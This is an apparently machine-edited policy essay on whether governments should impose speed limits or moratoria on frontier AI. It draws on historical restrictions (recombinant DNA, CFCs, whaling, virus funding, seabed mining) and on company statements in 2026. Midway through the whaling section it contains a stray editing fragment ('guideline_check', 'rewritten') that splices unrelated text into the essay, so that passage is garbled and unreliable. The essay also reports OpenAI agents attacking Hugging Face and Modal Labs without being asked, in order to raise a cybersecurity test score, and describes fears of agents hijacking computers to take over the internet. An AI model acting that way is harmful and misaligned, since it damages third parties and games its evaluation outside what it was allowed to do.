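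*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns both from each increase in a technology's scale and from the passage of time. A firm decides how far to scale up the technology and cannot later scale it down. The firm wants to expand more than society would like, because it bears only part of the harm or takes an unusually large share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator.

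Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should cap expansion of the technology at the pace it would choose itself, given what it knows, and revise the cap as it learns more. The regulator does not need to know everything the firm knows, because a firm that is keener than society to expand will go slower than the cap only if it has a reason for caution that society would share. They prove that no other policy guarantees a better result across everything the firm might know or want. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

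The model allows a moratorium, which is a speed limit of zero, when the evidence is bad enough. But Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems did no significant harm and developers learned a great deal from building them. This is fair evidence that continuing was informative but weaker evidence that it was wise, since someone who had put the risk for those years at 5% would also have expected nothing terrible to happen.

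A halt can also be hard to reverse. Research teams break up, a country that gives up a lead may not regain it, and an agency with new powers may want to keep them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that some actors might work to keep an agreement in place even after safe and beneficial development becomes possible. The OECD finds that both acting and waiting can be irreversible in climate policy, because money spent on unnecessary controls cannot be recovered, and neither can a stable climate if controls come too late. Governments therefore have to compare the hard-to-reverse effects of a halt with those of continued development. Repealing a law is usually difficult, but recalling a superintelligence that has escaped control might be impossible, so this comparison favours a halt when superintelligence seems close. It favours a halt much less when only moderately stronger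 systems are expected.

### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) calls the timing problem an "evidence dilemma", because AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks and how to reduce them arrives slowly. More than 100 experts contributed to this scientific review, which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley in Britain. As the law firm Wiggin summarises the dilemma, governments may hold back innovation if they act quickly on limited evidence, but may intervene too late if they wait for enough evidence. Early rules may also be wrong and hard to remove.

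Whether to wait depends partly on how likely a timely warning is. In the earlier example, suppose p is 20%, roughly the average of the two experts' estimates, with L at 1,000, e at 50% and D at 50. Adopting the moratorium now has an expected benefit of 100 and a downside of 50, for an expected net gain of 50. Suppose instead that the government waits for a clear warning and adopts the moratorium only if one comes. Let w be the chance that, if the danger is real, a warning comes early enough for the moratorium to work as well as it would today. The expected net gain from waiting is then p·w·(e·L − D), or 90w, which is more than 50 only if w is above about 56%.

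Waiting has a large advantage in this calculation, because a government that waits never imposes a halt when there is no danger. Even so, waiting is the better choice only if a timely warning is more likely than not. The calculation also leaves out two things that would strengthen the case for acting now. A government could end an early moratorium as soon as reassuring evidence arrived, which would lower D, and a government that waited would sometimes respond to a false alarm with a halt it did not need.

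There are reasons to doubt that w is high. The concerned experts and sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected new evidence to close little of the gap between them by 2030, and if agreement depends on visible danger, it might come late. However, AI may do obvious but limited damage well before it could threaten humanity, and that could be enough warning.

Governments can also make a warning more useful by preparing for it. If they already know where the chips are and have agreed how to inspect them, they need less time to act. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something close to this. Such preparations make sense even for people who think p is below the threshold today, provided that they are much less burdensome than a halt.

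### Who has to prove what

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to turn such reasoning into law. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment and development, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This version fits the threshold rule well, since disagreement does not justify delay but measures must still be cost-effective. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something potentially dangerous to show first that it is safe. Business & Finance described the experts who signed the 2023 pause letter as following the precautionary principle, but the letter asked only for a six-month pause.

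The *Statement on Superintelligence* goes further, because its ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. This reverses ordinary law, under which a company may develop a technology while experts argue about it. Supporters differ on whether to call the proposal a ban. The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, who signed it, as saying that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Both descriptions are accurate, since a safety requirement that nobody can yet meet has the same effect as a ban.

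Tegmark defends the requirement as normal practice. In his debate with Ball, he pointed out that companies must satisfy independent experts before they sell medicines or aircraft. Ball replied that nobody can prove a negative, and that aviation regulators set standards for parts, materials and management that a manufacturer can show it meets, rather than asking it to prove that a plane will never crash. Tegmark agreed, and said that AI companies could likewise give independent experts numerical estimates of the chance of various harms and let them decide whether the benefits are greater.

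In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe. He thinks developers should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is more workable than demanding proof, but it still requires a way to measure the risk. Aircraft engineers have data from many flights and failures, but nobody has comparable data for superintelligence.

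Tegmark's licensing system would also be easier to satisfy than the Statement he supports. A regulator can approve a drug while some scientists object, but a broad consensus requires most objectors to change their minds. The Statement does not define "broad". If it meant nine experts in ten, slightly more than a tenth could keep the ban in place. Suppose that 90% of experts put the risk of going ahead at 0.1% and the other 10% put it at 20%. The average is about 2%. If the highest acceptable risk is 10%, the government should lift the ban, but the consensus condition could prevent it. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.4%, the government should keep the ban, and the minority's objections would benefit everyone.

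Requiring expert consensus before a government may impose a ban gives the least worried experts a veto, just as requiring it before lifting a ban gives one to the most worried. Critics who object to one veto should not assume the other is justified. The choice between them depends on which mistake would be worse, and requiring consensus to lift a ban makes sense only if wrongly proceeding would do far more harm than wrongly waiting.

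Experts cannot settle that comparison alone. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* considers a council of experts that would decide when to relax an agreement, and expects states to resist it. One state might worry most about unemployment and another about losing control of AI, and states together might be more or less cautious than the council. Even a council that agreed on p and e would have no special authority over L and D, because those depend on how people value safety, wealth and time. The Statement partly recognises this by requiring public support.

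A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met the Statement's conditions. Probably very few did before people began to use them. But the Statement applies to only one technology, and its supporters have a reason to treat that one differently. Societies could survive their mistakes with cars and chemicals and correct them later, so L was limited and the threshold was high. Scher and colleagues say that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies, but defend this one as an exception.

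The exception holds only if a law can separate superintelligence from everything else, and Ball doubts that it can. He imagines an AI that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up many sciences and is a better programmer and legal reasoner than any human, but isn't the kind of danger Tegmark fears. He thinks a law that defined superintelligence would probably ban it. Tegmark would avoid the need for a definition by listing harms that companies must rule out, but a regulator unsure how to test for those harms might still refuse the useful system along with the dangerous one.

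The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle more generally in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. He argues that every option carries risks, so a strong version of the principle forbids them all, including doing nothing. Slow drug approval protects some patients from a harmful drug but leaves others without one that would have saved them. People overlook the contradiction because they notice some dangers more readily than others. Similarly, a strict rule against AI might protect people from a dangerous system but deprive them of medical advances.

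Sunstein does support special measures against catastrophic risks, including some whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as governments consider the cost of the measures and the new dangers they create. A ban on superintelligence could pass this test more easily than a general rule against unproven technology. But its supporters would have to compare the risk of losing control of AI with both the worst possible results of enforcing the ban and the loss of better products.

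## Moratoria that were adopted before scientists agreed

Scientists and governments have sometimes restricted an activity before experts agreed about its dangers. Biologists paused some genetic experiments in 1974 without knowing whether they were dangerous. Governments voted to end commercial whaling in 1982 without a recommendation from their own scientific committee, and in 1987 they agreed to cut the chemicals suspected of destroying the ozone layer before anyone had proved the link. The United States stopped funding certain virus experiments in 2014 while virologists argued about them in public. Governments are now divided over mining the deep seabed. None of the four earlier restrictions needed that agreement among experts, but each had other advantages, and AI lacks several of them.

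### The recombinant DNA pause, 1974–75

In the early 1970s molecular biologists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into recombinant DNA. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) recounts how researchers at a June 1973 conference heard about an enzyme that made the joining easy, and voted the next morning to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. A committee under Paul Berg of Stanford University met for one day in April 1974. In July it asked scientists worldwide to defer experiments that might give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could carry it into other cells.

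Nobody knew how dangerous these experiments were. A meeting in January 1973 had found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in humans. The available data also suggested no change in cancer rates among several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with a monkey virus. One senior official at the Academy worried as much about "unreasonably gloomy predictions" as about the hazards. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 request but opposed regulation, according to *Asilomar Returns*. Most biologists did agree that a short wait was worthwhile, and The Scientist's *Another Asilomar?* calls the moratorium "voluntary and widely accepted". Under the threshold rule, D was small enough that people with very different estimates of p could support the same measure.

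Nobody inspected laboratories, but the field was small and much of its money came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists also get credit for a discovery only by publishing it, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal that they had done so to benefit. None of this protected against secret work. Thorsteinson points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the Soviet Union kept splicing DNA in its hidden biological weapons programme.

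The pause ended in February 1975, when about 150 scientists, most of them American, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on how to resume. NIH issued safety guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. The scientists' agreement did not settle the matter for everyone else. Fredrickson describes half a decade of public conflict after Asilomar, including attempts to stop the research through Congress and the courts.

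### The pause in virus funding, 2014–17

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. In 2012 flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year. In the summer of 2014 US government laboratories may have exposed dozens of staff to anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox were found in a government storeroom. On 17 October the White House paused new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals.

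By then, scientists had organised on both sides. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the experiments until someone had weighed their risks and benefits. Scientists for Science replied that the work was essential and that existing precautions were adequate. The government could stop funding the experiments without deciding which group was right. The laboratory accidents had made assurances about safety harder to trust, although they involved neither the viruses nor the experiments that the government paused.

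The pause initially stopped only 21 projects, and NIH later allowed 10 of them to continue, according to Francis Collins, then NIH's director. Grant officers could check compliance for federally funded work, but the government could only ask privately funded researchers to join in, and foreign laboratories without American money were free to carry on. The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals one at a time. The dispute continued, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause in funding for dangerous gain-of-function work.

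### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and electronics because they are stable, nontoxic and fairly cheap. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, concluded that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, where radiation breaks them down and releases chlorine. Other scientists had already suggested that chlorine there would destroy ozone, which shields life from harmful ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to a cap that tightened over time rather than a halt. They would halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and freeze those of halons, a related group.

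The scientific case was incomplete when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told a US Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the treaty rested on "unproven scientific theories". Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and computer models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission levels. In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international panel confirmed the loss and the role of CFCs. Benedick had reason to make the negotiators look far-sighted, but the legal scholar Lori Talbot, in *Recent Developments in the Montreal Protocol*, also writes that the causal link between CFCs and ozone loss was uncertain until after governments had signed.

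Scientific agreement still mattered. Benedick calls international consensus "essential" and credits a three-volume assessment by about 150 scientists of various nationalities. The assessment gave negotiators a common body of data, including an agreed account of what was still unknown. The scientists did not have to agree that CFCs were already thinning the ozone layer.

A visible event helped too. In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station in early spring was about 40% below its level in the 1960s. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits this "ozone hole" with spurring the treaty, while Benedick says that most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes. Both accounts can be true, since the hole could alarm ministers before scientists had explained it. The warning also came late. Chlorine over Antarctica had more than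 tripled without any visible effect before ozone suddenly collapsed, and American and Japanese satellites missed the collapse because their software discarded readings far below what the models predicted. This weakens the case for waiting for a clear warning about AI.

The European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed controls on CFCs, and billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on the chemicals. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, the American producer DuPont told Congress in 1987 that the science was not conclusive, although a coalition of about 500 American producers and users had already accepted the idea of international controls by September 1986. Good substitutes did not yet exist for every use, and Benedick says that the treaty's first targets were beyond the best available technology. The treaty made the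 search for substitutes profitable by guaranteeing that the market for CFCs would shrink. Companies found them sooner and more cheaply than expected. AT&T, for instance, began cleaning circuit boards with a product derived from citrus fruit.

Each country reports its production and consumption against its own baseline, and scientists can check the totals by sampling the air. In 2018 they found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. The treaty now covers more than 90 chemicals and nearly every country. IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* reports that scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic.

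### The whaling moratorium, 1982

The International Whaling Commission sets catch limits for its member states, and changing a limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. In July 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set every commercial limit to zero from the 1985–86 season. The House Committee on Foreign Affairs' *Review of the 34th International Whaling Commission Meeting* (1982) contains a detailed account by congressional staff who attended.

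The Commission's Scientific Committee had not recommended a general halt, although the whaling treaty requires decisions to be based on scientific findings. Norway called the proposal an abdication of scientific responsibility. Even the Seychelles, which proposed the halt, had said that the minke whales of the Southern Hemisphere were clearly in no danger of extinction. Supporters instead pointed to how little anyone knew about whale stocks. Most of the Scientific Committee thought earlier estimates had put one Peruvian stock at two to six times its real size. Holt explains in *Dealing in Whales* that the catch limit for minke whales in the northeast Atlantic had been the average of past catches because scientists had found no trend in the population. The congressional staff thought these uncertainties had persuaded some uncommitted states to err on the side of caution and vote for the moratorium.

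The whaling moratorium also passed because the Commission's membership had changed. The Commission had about 20 members through the 1970s, and its eight to ten whaling states could block any proposal. Between 1980 and 1982 another 18 countries joined, most of them opposed to whaling. *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling* (1992) finds that by then environmental campaigners had more influence on governments than whale scientists did. To secure a majority, the moratorium's supporters also delayed the halt for three years and allowed 1983 catch limits about 6,000 whales higher than the Commission's Technical Committee had proposed.

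A member that objects to a decision in time is not bound by it, and Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union all objected. The United States had more leverage than the Commission, because American law required the government to cut fishing rights in American waters for any country it found to be undermining whale conservation, and allowed the president to ban imports of that country's fish. Japan withdrew its objection after being threatened with these penalties, according to Statista's *Whaling No End in Sight*, but then killed 17,637 whales under scientific research permits between 1987 and 2019, when it left the Commission. EIA's *End Commercial Whaling* (2024) counts more than 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland since 1986. That is under 1,200 a year, compared with a worldwide limit of about 14,000 in 1982, so the moratorium prevented most of the killing despite its large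 loopholes.

text's absence of any, so none needs justifying.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In 1982 the Commission promised to complete a full scientific assessment by 1990 at the latest and then consider new limits. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) argues that members therefore agreed to a temporary suspension, and quotes Britain's 1981 statement that it wanted "a moratorium and not a permanent ban". Morishita is a Japanese fisheries scientist, and Japan has an interest in this reading, but the text of the decision supports it. The zero limits have nonetheless lasted for 40 years. Antigua and Barbuda, which voted for them in 1982, proposed a way to resume commercial whaling at the Commission's meeting in autumn 2026. *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026) reports that Grenada, which had not co-sponsored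 the proposal, withdrew it on the last day. Iceland's government now plans its own permanent ban, according to *Iceland Moves to End Commercial Whaling* (All Things Nordic, 2026).

### A suspension that failed

At the same whaling meeting, the Commission ended a suspension of sperm whale hunting in the western North Pacific that had lasted only a year. It had imposed the suspension in 1981, to last until it and its Scientific Committee could agree on a catch limit. They reached no agreement at special meetings in March 1982, and in July the Scientific Committee again recommended no limit. The Seychelles complained that Japan had not released the data behind one set of population estimates. The Technical Committee voted 22 to 6 against Japan's request to resume hunting at the old level of 890 whales.

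Two days after that committee finished its work, the full Commission lifted the suspension by 14 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, although the scientists still had not agreed. It gave Japan a quota of 850 whales over two seasons. The United States and several other opponents of whaling voted for the change as one of the concessions they made to get the wider moratorium.

The sperm whale suspension ended even though nobody had met its exit condition, and the wider moratorium continued long after its review date. Exit conditions evidently matter little when enough members want something else. A ban on superintelligence that is meant to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" could likewise end before that consensus exists, or never end even if it does.

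### Deep-seabed mining

Companies want to collect metal-rich rocks called polymetallic nodules from the deep ocean floor. The International Seabed Authority, a body associated with the United Nations, regulates mining beyond national waters. It has issued 31 exploration contracts but has never adopted rules for commercial extraction. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026) reports that more than 40 governments support a moratorium until they know more about the environmental risks, and that much of the debate has been about whether anyone knows enough to write the rules. The Authority has not voted for a moratorium, but its delay in adopting rules has had a similar effect. Its council put off the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration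 deal*.

The United States never joined the treaty that gives the Authority its powers. After President Trump ordered the development of an American seabed mining industry in 2025, companies began applying to the US government for mining rights in international waters. Mongabay's *US deep-sea mining claims in Pacific's high seas* (2026) reports that these claims now rival the area the Authority has set aside. According to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), one applicant, The Metals Company, expected a permit decision by mid-December 2026. *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026), by the campaign group Seas At Risk, reports that the United States auctioned its first commercial leases for deep-sea mining in November, days after a court found that regulators had broken the law.

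*The plume carries no flag* (Mathlouthi, 2026) argues that customary international law still obliges the United States to prevent pollution and to assess environmental effects before mining starts. That may be right, but a legal duty does little unless someone enforces it. The whaling moratorium was enforced by the United States, which had already given up commercial whaling and could threaten countries that had not, but in the seabed dispute the United States is the country leaving the system.

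### What took the place of consensus

| Restriction | Expert opinion at the time | What made action possible | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Hazard unknown | Small field, short wait, public funding | Informal, by colleagues |
| Whaling, 1982 | No recommendation for a general halt | New voting majority, American threats, shrinking industry | Reported catches, observers |
| CFCs, 1987 | Theory unproven, data shared | Ozone hole, prospect of substitutes | National reports, air samples |
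| Virus funding, 2014 | Openly split | Accidents, control of grants | Grant conditions |
| Seabed mining, undecided | Dispute over whether enough is known | Absence of mining rules | Licences, which the US now issues separately |

A list of famous moratoria will mostly contain ones that governments or scientists adopted, and will miss the proposals that failed. The United Nations called for a ten-year halt to whaling in 1972, but the Commission rejected one proposal after another before adopting a moratorium in 1982. Fisheries and Oceans Canada records that Canada voted against several moratoria at one of those earlier meetings because the Scientific Committee had not clearly recommended one. Lack of consensus therefore does sometimes stop governments from supporting a moratorium. The cases prove that a moratorium can pass without consensus, but estimating how often this happens would require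 a list of every serious proposal.

### How far AI resembles these cases

Thorsteinson doubts that a voluntary moratorium would work for AI. The biologists of 1975 were few and mostly American, while AI researchers are numerous and spread around the world. The DNA pause lasted seven months, and the scientists expected to resume afterwards, whereas a useful AI pause might need to be much longer and have no fixed end. These are good objections to a research ban, which would have to cover all those researchers, but they are weaker against a training cap, because only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model.

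Asking for only a short pause is also not enough to get one adopted. AI companies ignored the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which was about as long as the biologists' pause. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* adds that development seemed to speed up, and that Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, went on to found an AI company. Berg's committee had an advantage over the letter's organisers because it was asking colleagues to defer experiments that its own members might have done. Berg had already postponed one such experiment in 1971 after other scientists criticised it. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a joint commitment by the heads of the leading companies, each of whom would fall behind if the others cheated.

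Governments have less financial control over AI than they had over biology. NIH could stop virus experiments by withholding grants, but private investors and customers pay for most frontier AI. For similar leverage, a government would have to control something else developers need, such as advanced chips or permission to build data centres.

Governments restricted CFCs even though thousands of products contained them, so high profits do not make a restriction impossible. This is the best reply to the profit part of a common objection, that no government has given up a technology as profitable and as useful to armies as AI. But buyers of CFCs wanted cold food and clean circuit boards, which other chemicals could provide, and chemical companies could hope to sell the replacements. Present AI systems could supply some of what people want from more advanced ones, but nothing else would give a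 country or company the advantages of having superintelligence first. The CFC case therefore does not show that governments would accept a restriction without a substitute.

The objection is even stronger for military value, because none of the five restrictions took away a capability that a major power thought might decide a war. The Soviet Union secretly pursued military uses of recombinant DNA despite having signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which provided for no routine inspections. An AI agreement would therefore need much stronger checks than the DNA pause had, perhaps closer to those for nuclear material. Outsiders might not notice violations as easily as they notice a whaling ship or a banned gas in the air.

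The *International AI Safety Report* already gives governments a joint account of what experts know and where they disagree, much as the ozone assessment did. But AI lacks a measurement like the ones that confirmed ozone loss in 1988 and allowed governments to tighten the ozone treaty with confidence. A government that restricted AI early might wait years without learning whether it had been right, and opponents would use that uncertainty to argue for lifting the restriction.

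There is also no AI equivalent of the Whaling Commission, where a three-quarters majority could set a worldwide limit. Creating one would not solve the main problem, which is that states could still opt out by objecting, as the whaling states did. American pressure limited the effect of those objections, and the United States also led the campaign for controls on CFCs despite having a large chemical industry. More than 40 governments support a moratorium on seabed mining, but that has not stopped the United States from acting on its own. For AI, agreement among the few countries that can build frontier systems would matter more than a large majority of states or a consensus of experts.

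## Who would have to support a moratorium, and where they stand

A worldwide moratorium on frontier AI would need the agreement of the American and Chinese governments, because nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law, and the president would have to sign it unless two-thirds of both houses overrode a veto. The companies have no formal vote, but they could slow down without a law, and their views affect what politicians consider possible. By December 2026 the heads of four leading American developers wanted to slow AI down but not halt it, and had called for slower progress. Most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, but neither government had accepted a limit on the speed of development.

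### What the companies' employees asked for

The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, starts from the companies' belief that they may soon automate AI research. AI systems would do most of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The signatories see a real risk that capabilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They think society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to make everyone slow down together. They therefore asked the US government only to help develop such tools.

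The number of signatories has grown from 1,171 to 1,386. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer and a co-founder of Google DeepMind, so some of the people who direct frontier research support the request. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic also endorsed it as a company. The total does not measure opinion inside the companies, since it leaves out everyone who disagreed or kept quiet.

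The signatories' personal comments vary. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, head of Safe Superintelligence, thought the effort would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad version could make things worse. People who want a slowdown now and people who only want the option of one could sign the same text, which probably helped it attract so many signatures.

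### Amodei's plan for pacing

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement and went further in an essay on 12 September, where he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up the development of better AI, and during the summer a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked other companies' computers without being asked to. The targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, and the cloud-computing company Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

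The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a group of more skilled agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

Amodei's plan has three parts, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. He cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and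 on limits to the speed of progress, with their governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, and would need ways to verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers have plenty to study in current models, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

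Democracies might not be able to gain that much time alone. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes Amodei's warning that they can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. Scher and colleagues put that lead at about six months in late 2025. If the lead is still that short, a delay of a year or two would require either China's cooperation or a longer American lead.

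ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He expected an agreement between the United States and its adversaries to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body, to be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement to be harder still.

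Amodei defended the speed limit by arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. The comparison may be too optimistic, because a country slightly behind in AI could fall much further behind if its rival's systems were improving themselves, whereas a country with slightly fewer missiles could still deter an attack. None of these three agreements would stop frontier development.

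### How other company heads responded

Three of Amodei's competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the AI developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, called the plan for outside evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

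OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

Berkowitz doubted that the company heads agreed on what "slow" meant. Later in the month, Altman said OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting model training. These statements are compatible, since a company can skip one training run and carry out others, but a regulator would still have a lot to define.

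### Promises that nobody can enforce

No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to give the evaluators access, and either company could withdraw it. Anthropic had at least begun working with them by November, according to Amodei. This work is useful preparation for a binding rule, because evaluators who already know how a company trains its models would more easily notice a violation.

A wider agreement followed on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of several companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the main commitments are that each company would set up strong internal controls,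 work with an independent auditor to assess them, and have a board committee review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (Hürriyet Daily News) states that it is not legally enforceable, although the accord's text allows the measures to be made law later.

Some companies were already taking some of these steps. A company could also keep all three commitments while developing AI faster than before, because they cover how it manages its work, not how fast it works. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should trust self-policing so much. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute, called for legal liability, regulation and a change in the race that drives companies to take risks.

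OpenAI's actions are better evidence of restraint. It paused its own model training after the Hugging Face attack, and the day before the White House meeting it halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. A company can evidently slow down for a time without being forced to. But it was up to OpenAI when to stop and when to start again, so a competitor or a foreign government could not rely on its restraint.

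### Competition, share offerings and antitrust law

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. All of them might be safer if they slowed down together, but a company that slows down alone may lose customers, investors and researchers to the others and still face the danger they pose.

Amodei's strategy for Anthropic has the same problem. He wants the company to start a "race to the top", in which other companies copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. In his November essay, he admits that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are far too low, objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence too. If he is right about the standards, the gain in safety is too small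 to make up for the extra speed.

Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing public share offerings that could break records. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was telling people about a potential market of $30 trillion while its chief executive called for a slowdown. Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Public shareholders who had bought in expecting rapid growth might well make a later slowdown harder.

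Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would most benefit the leader, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei's motives matter less if outsiders set and enforce the rules.

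Antitrust law is another obstacle. It restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to delay better products could look like an attempt to limit competition. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both can be right, because a company can test its own models more carefully without the agreement from rivals that a joint limit on speed would require.

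David Sacks, a former Trump official with a large following in Silicon Valley, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. This test is demanding because a company could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Passing it would be strong evidence of sincerity, and OpenAI has partly met it by halting a release and delaying its share offering.

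### Support for a halt

Anthropic has supported a halt only under certain conditions. In its June 2026 paper on recursive self-improvement, *When AI builds itself*, the company said it would support a coordinated international pause in some circumstances, according to *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Anthropic's paper also gave reasons for urgency. Its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, and the length of the tasks that AI could complete reliably was doubling about every four months.

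By November, Amodei was calling a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. The first is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to a halt that China also observes and others can verify. The other two would apply to any halt, even a perfectly verified one. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that building AI safely was impossible, but Anthropic itself would make that judgment.

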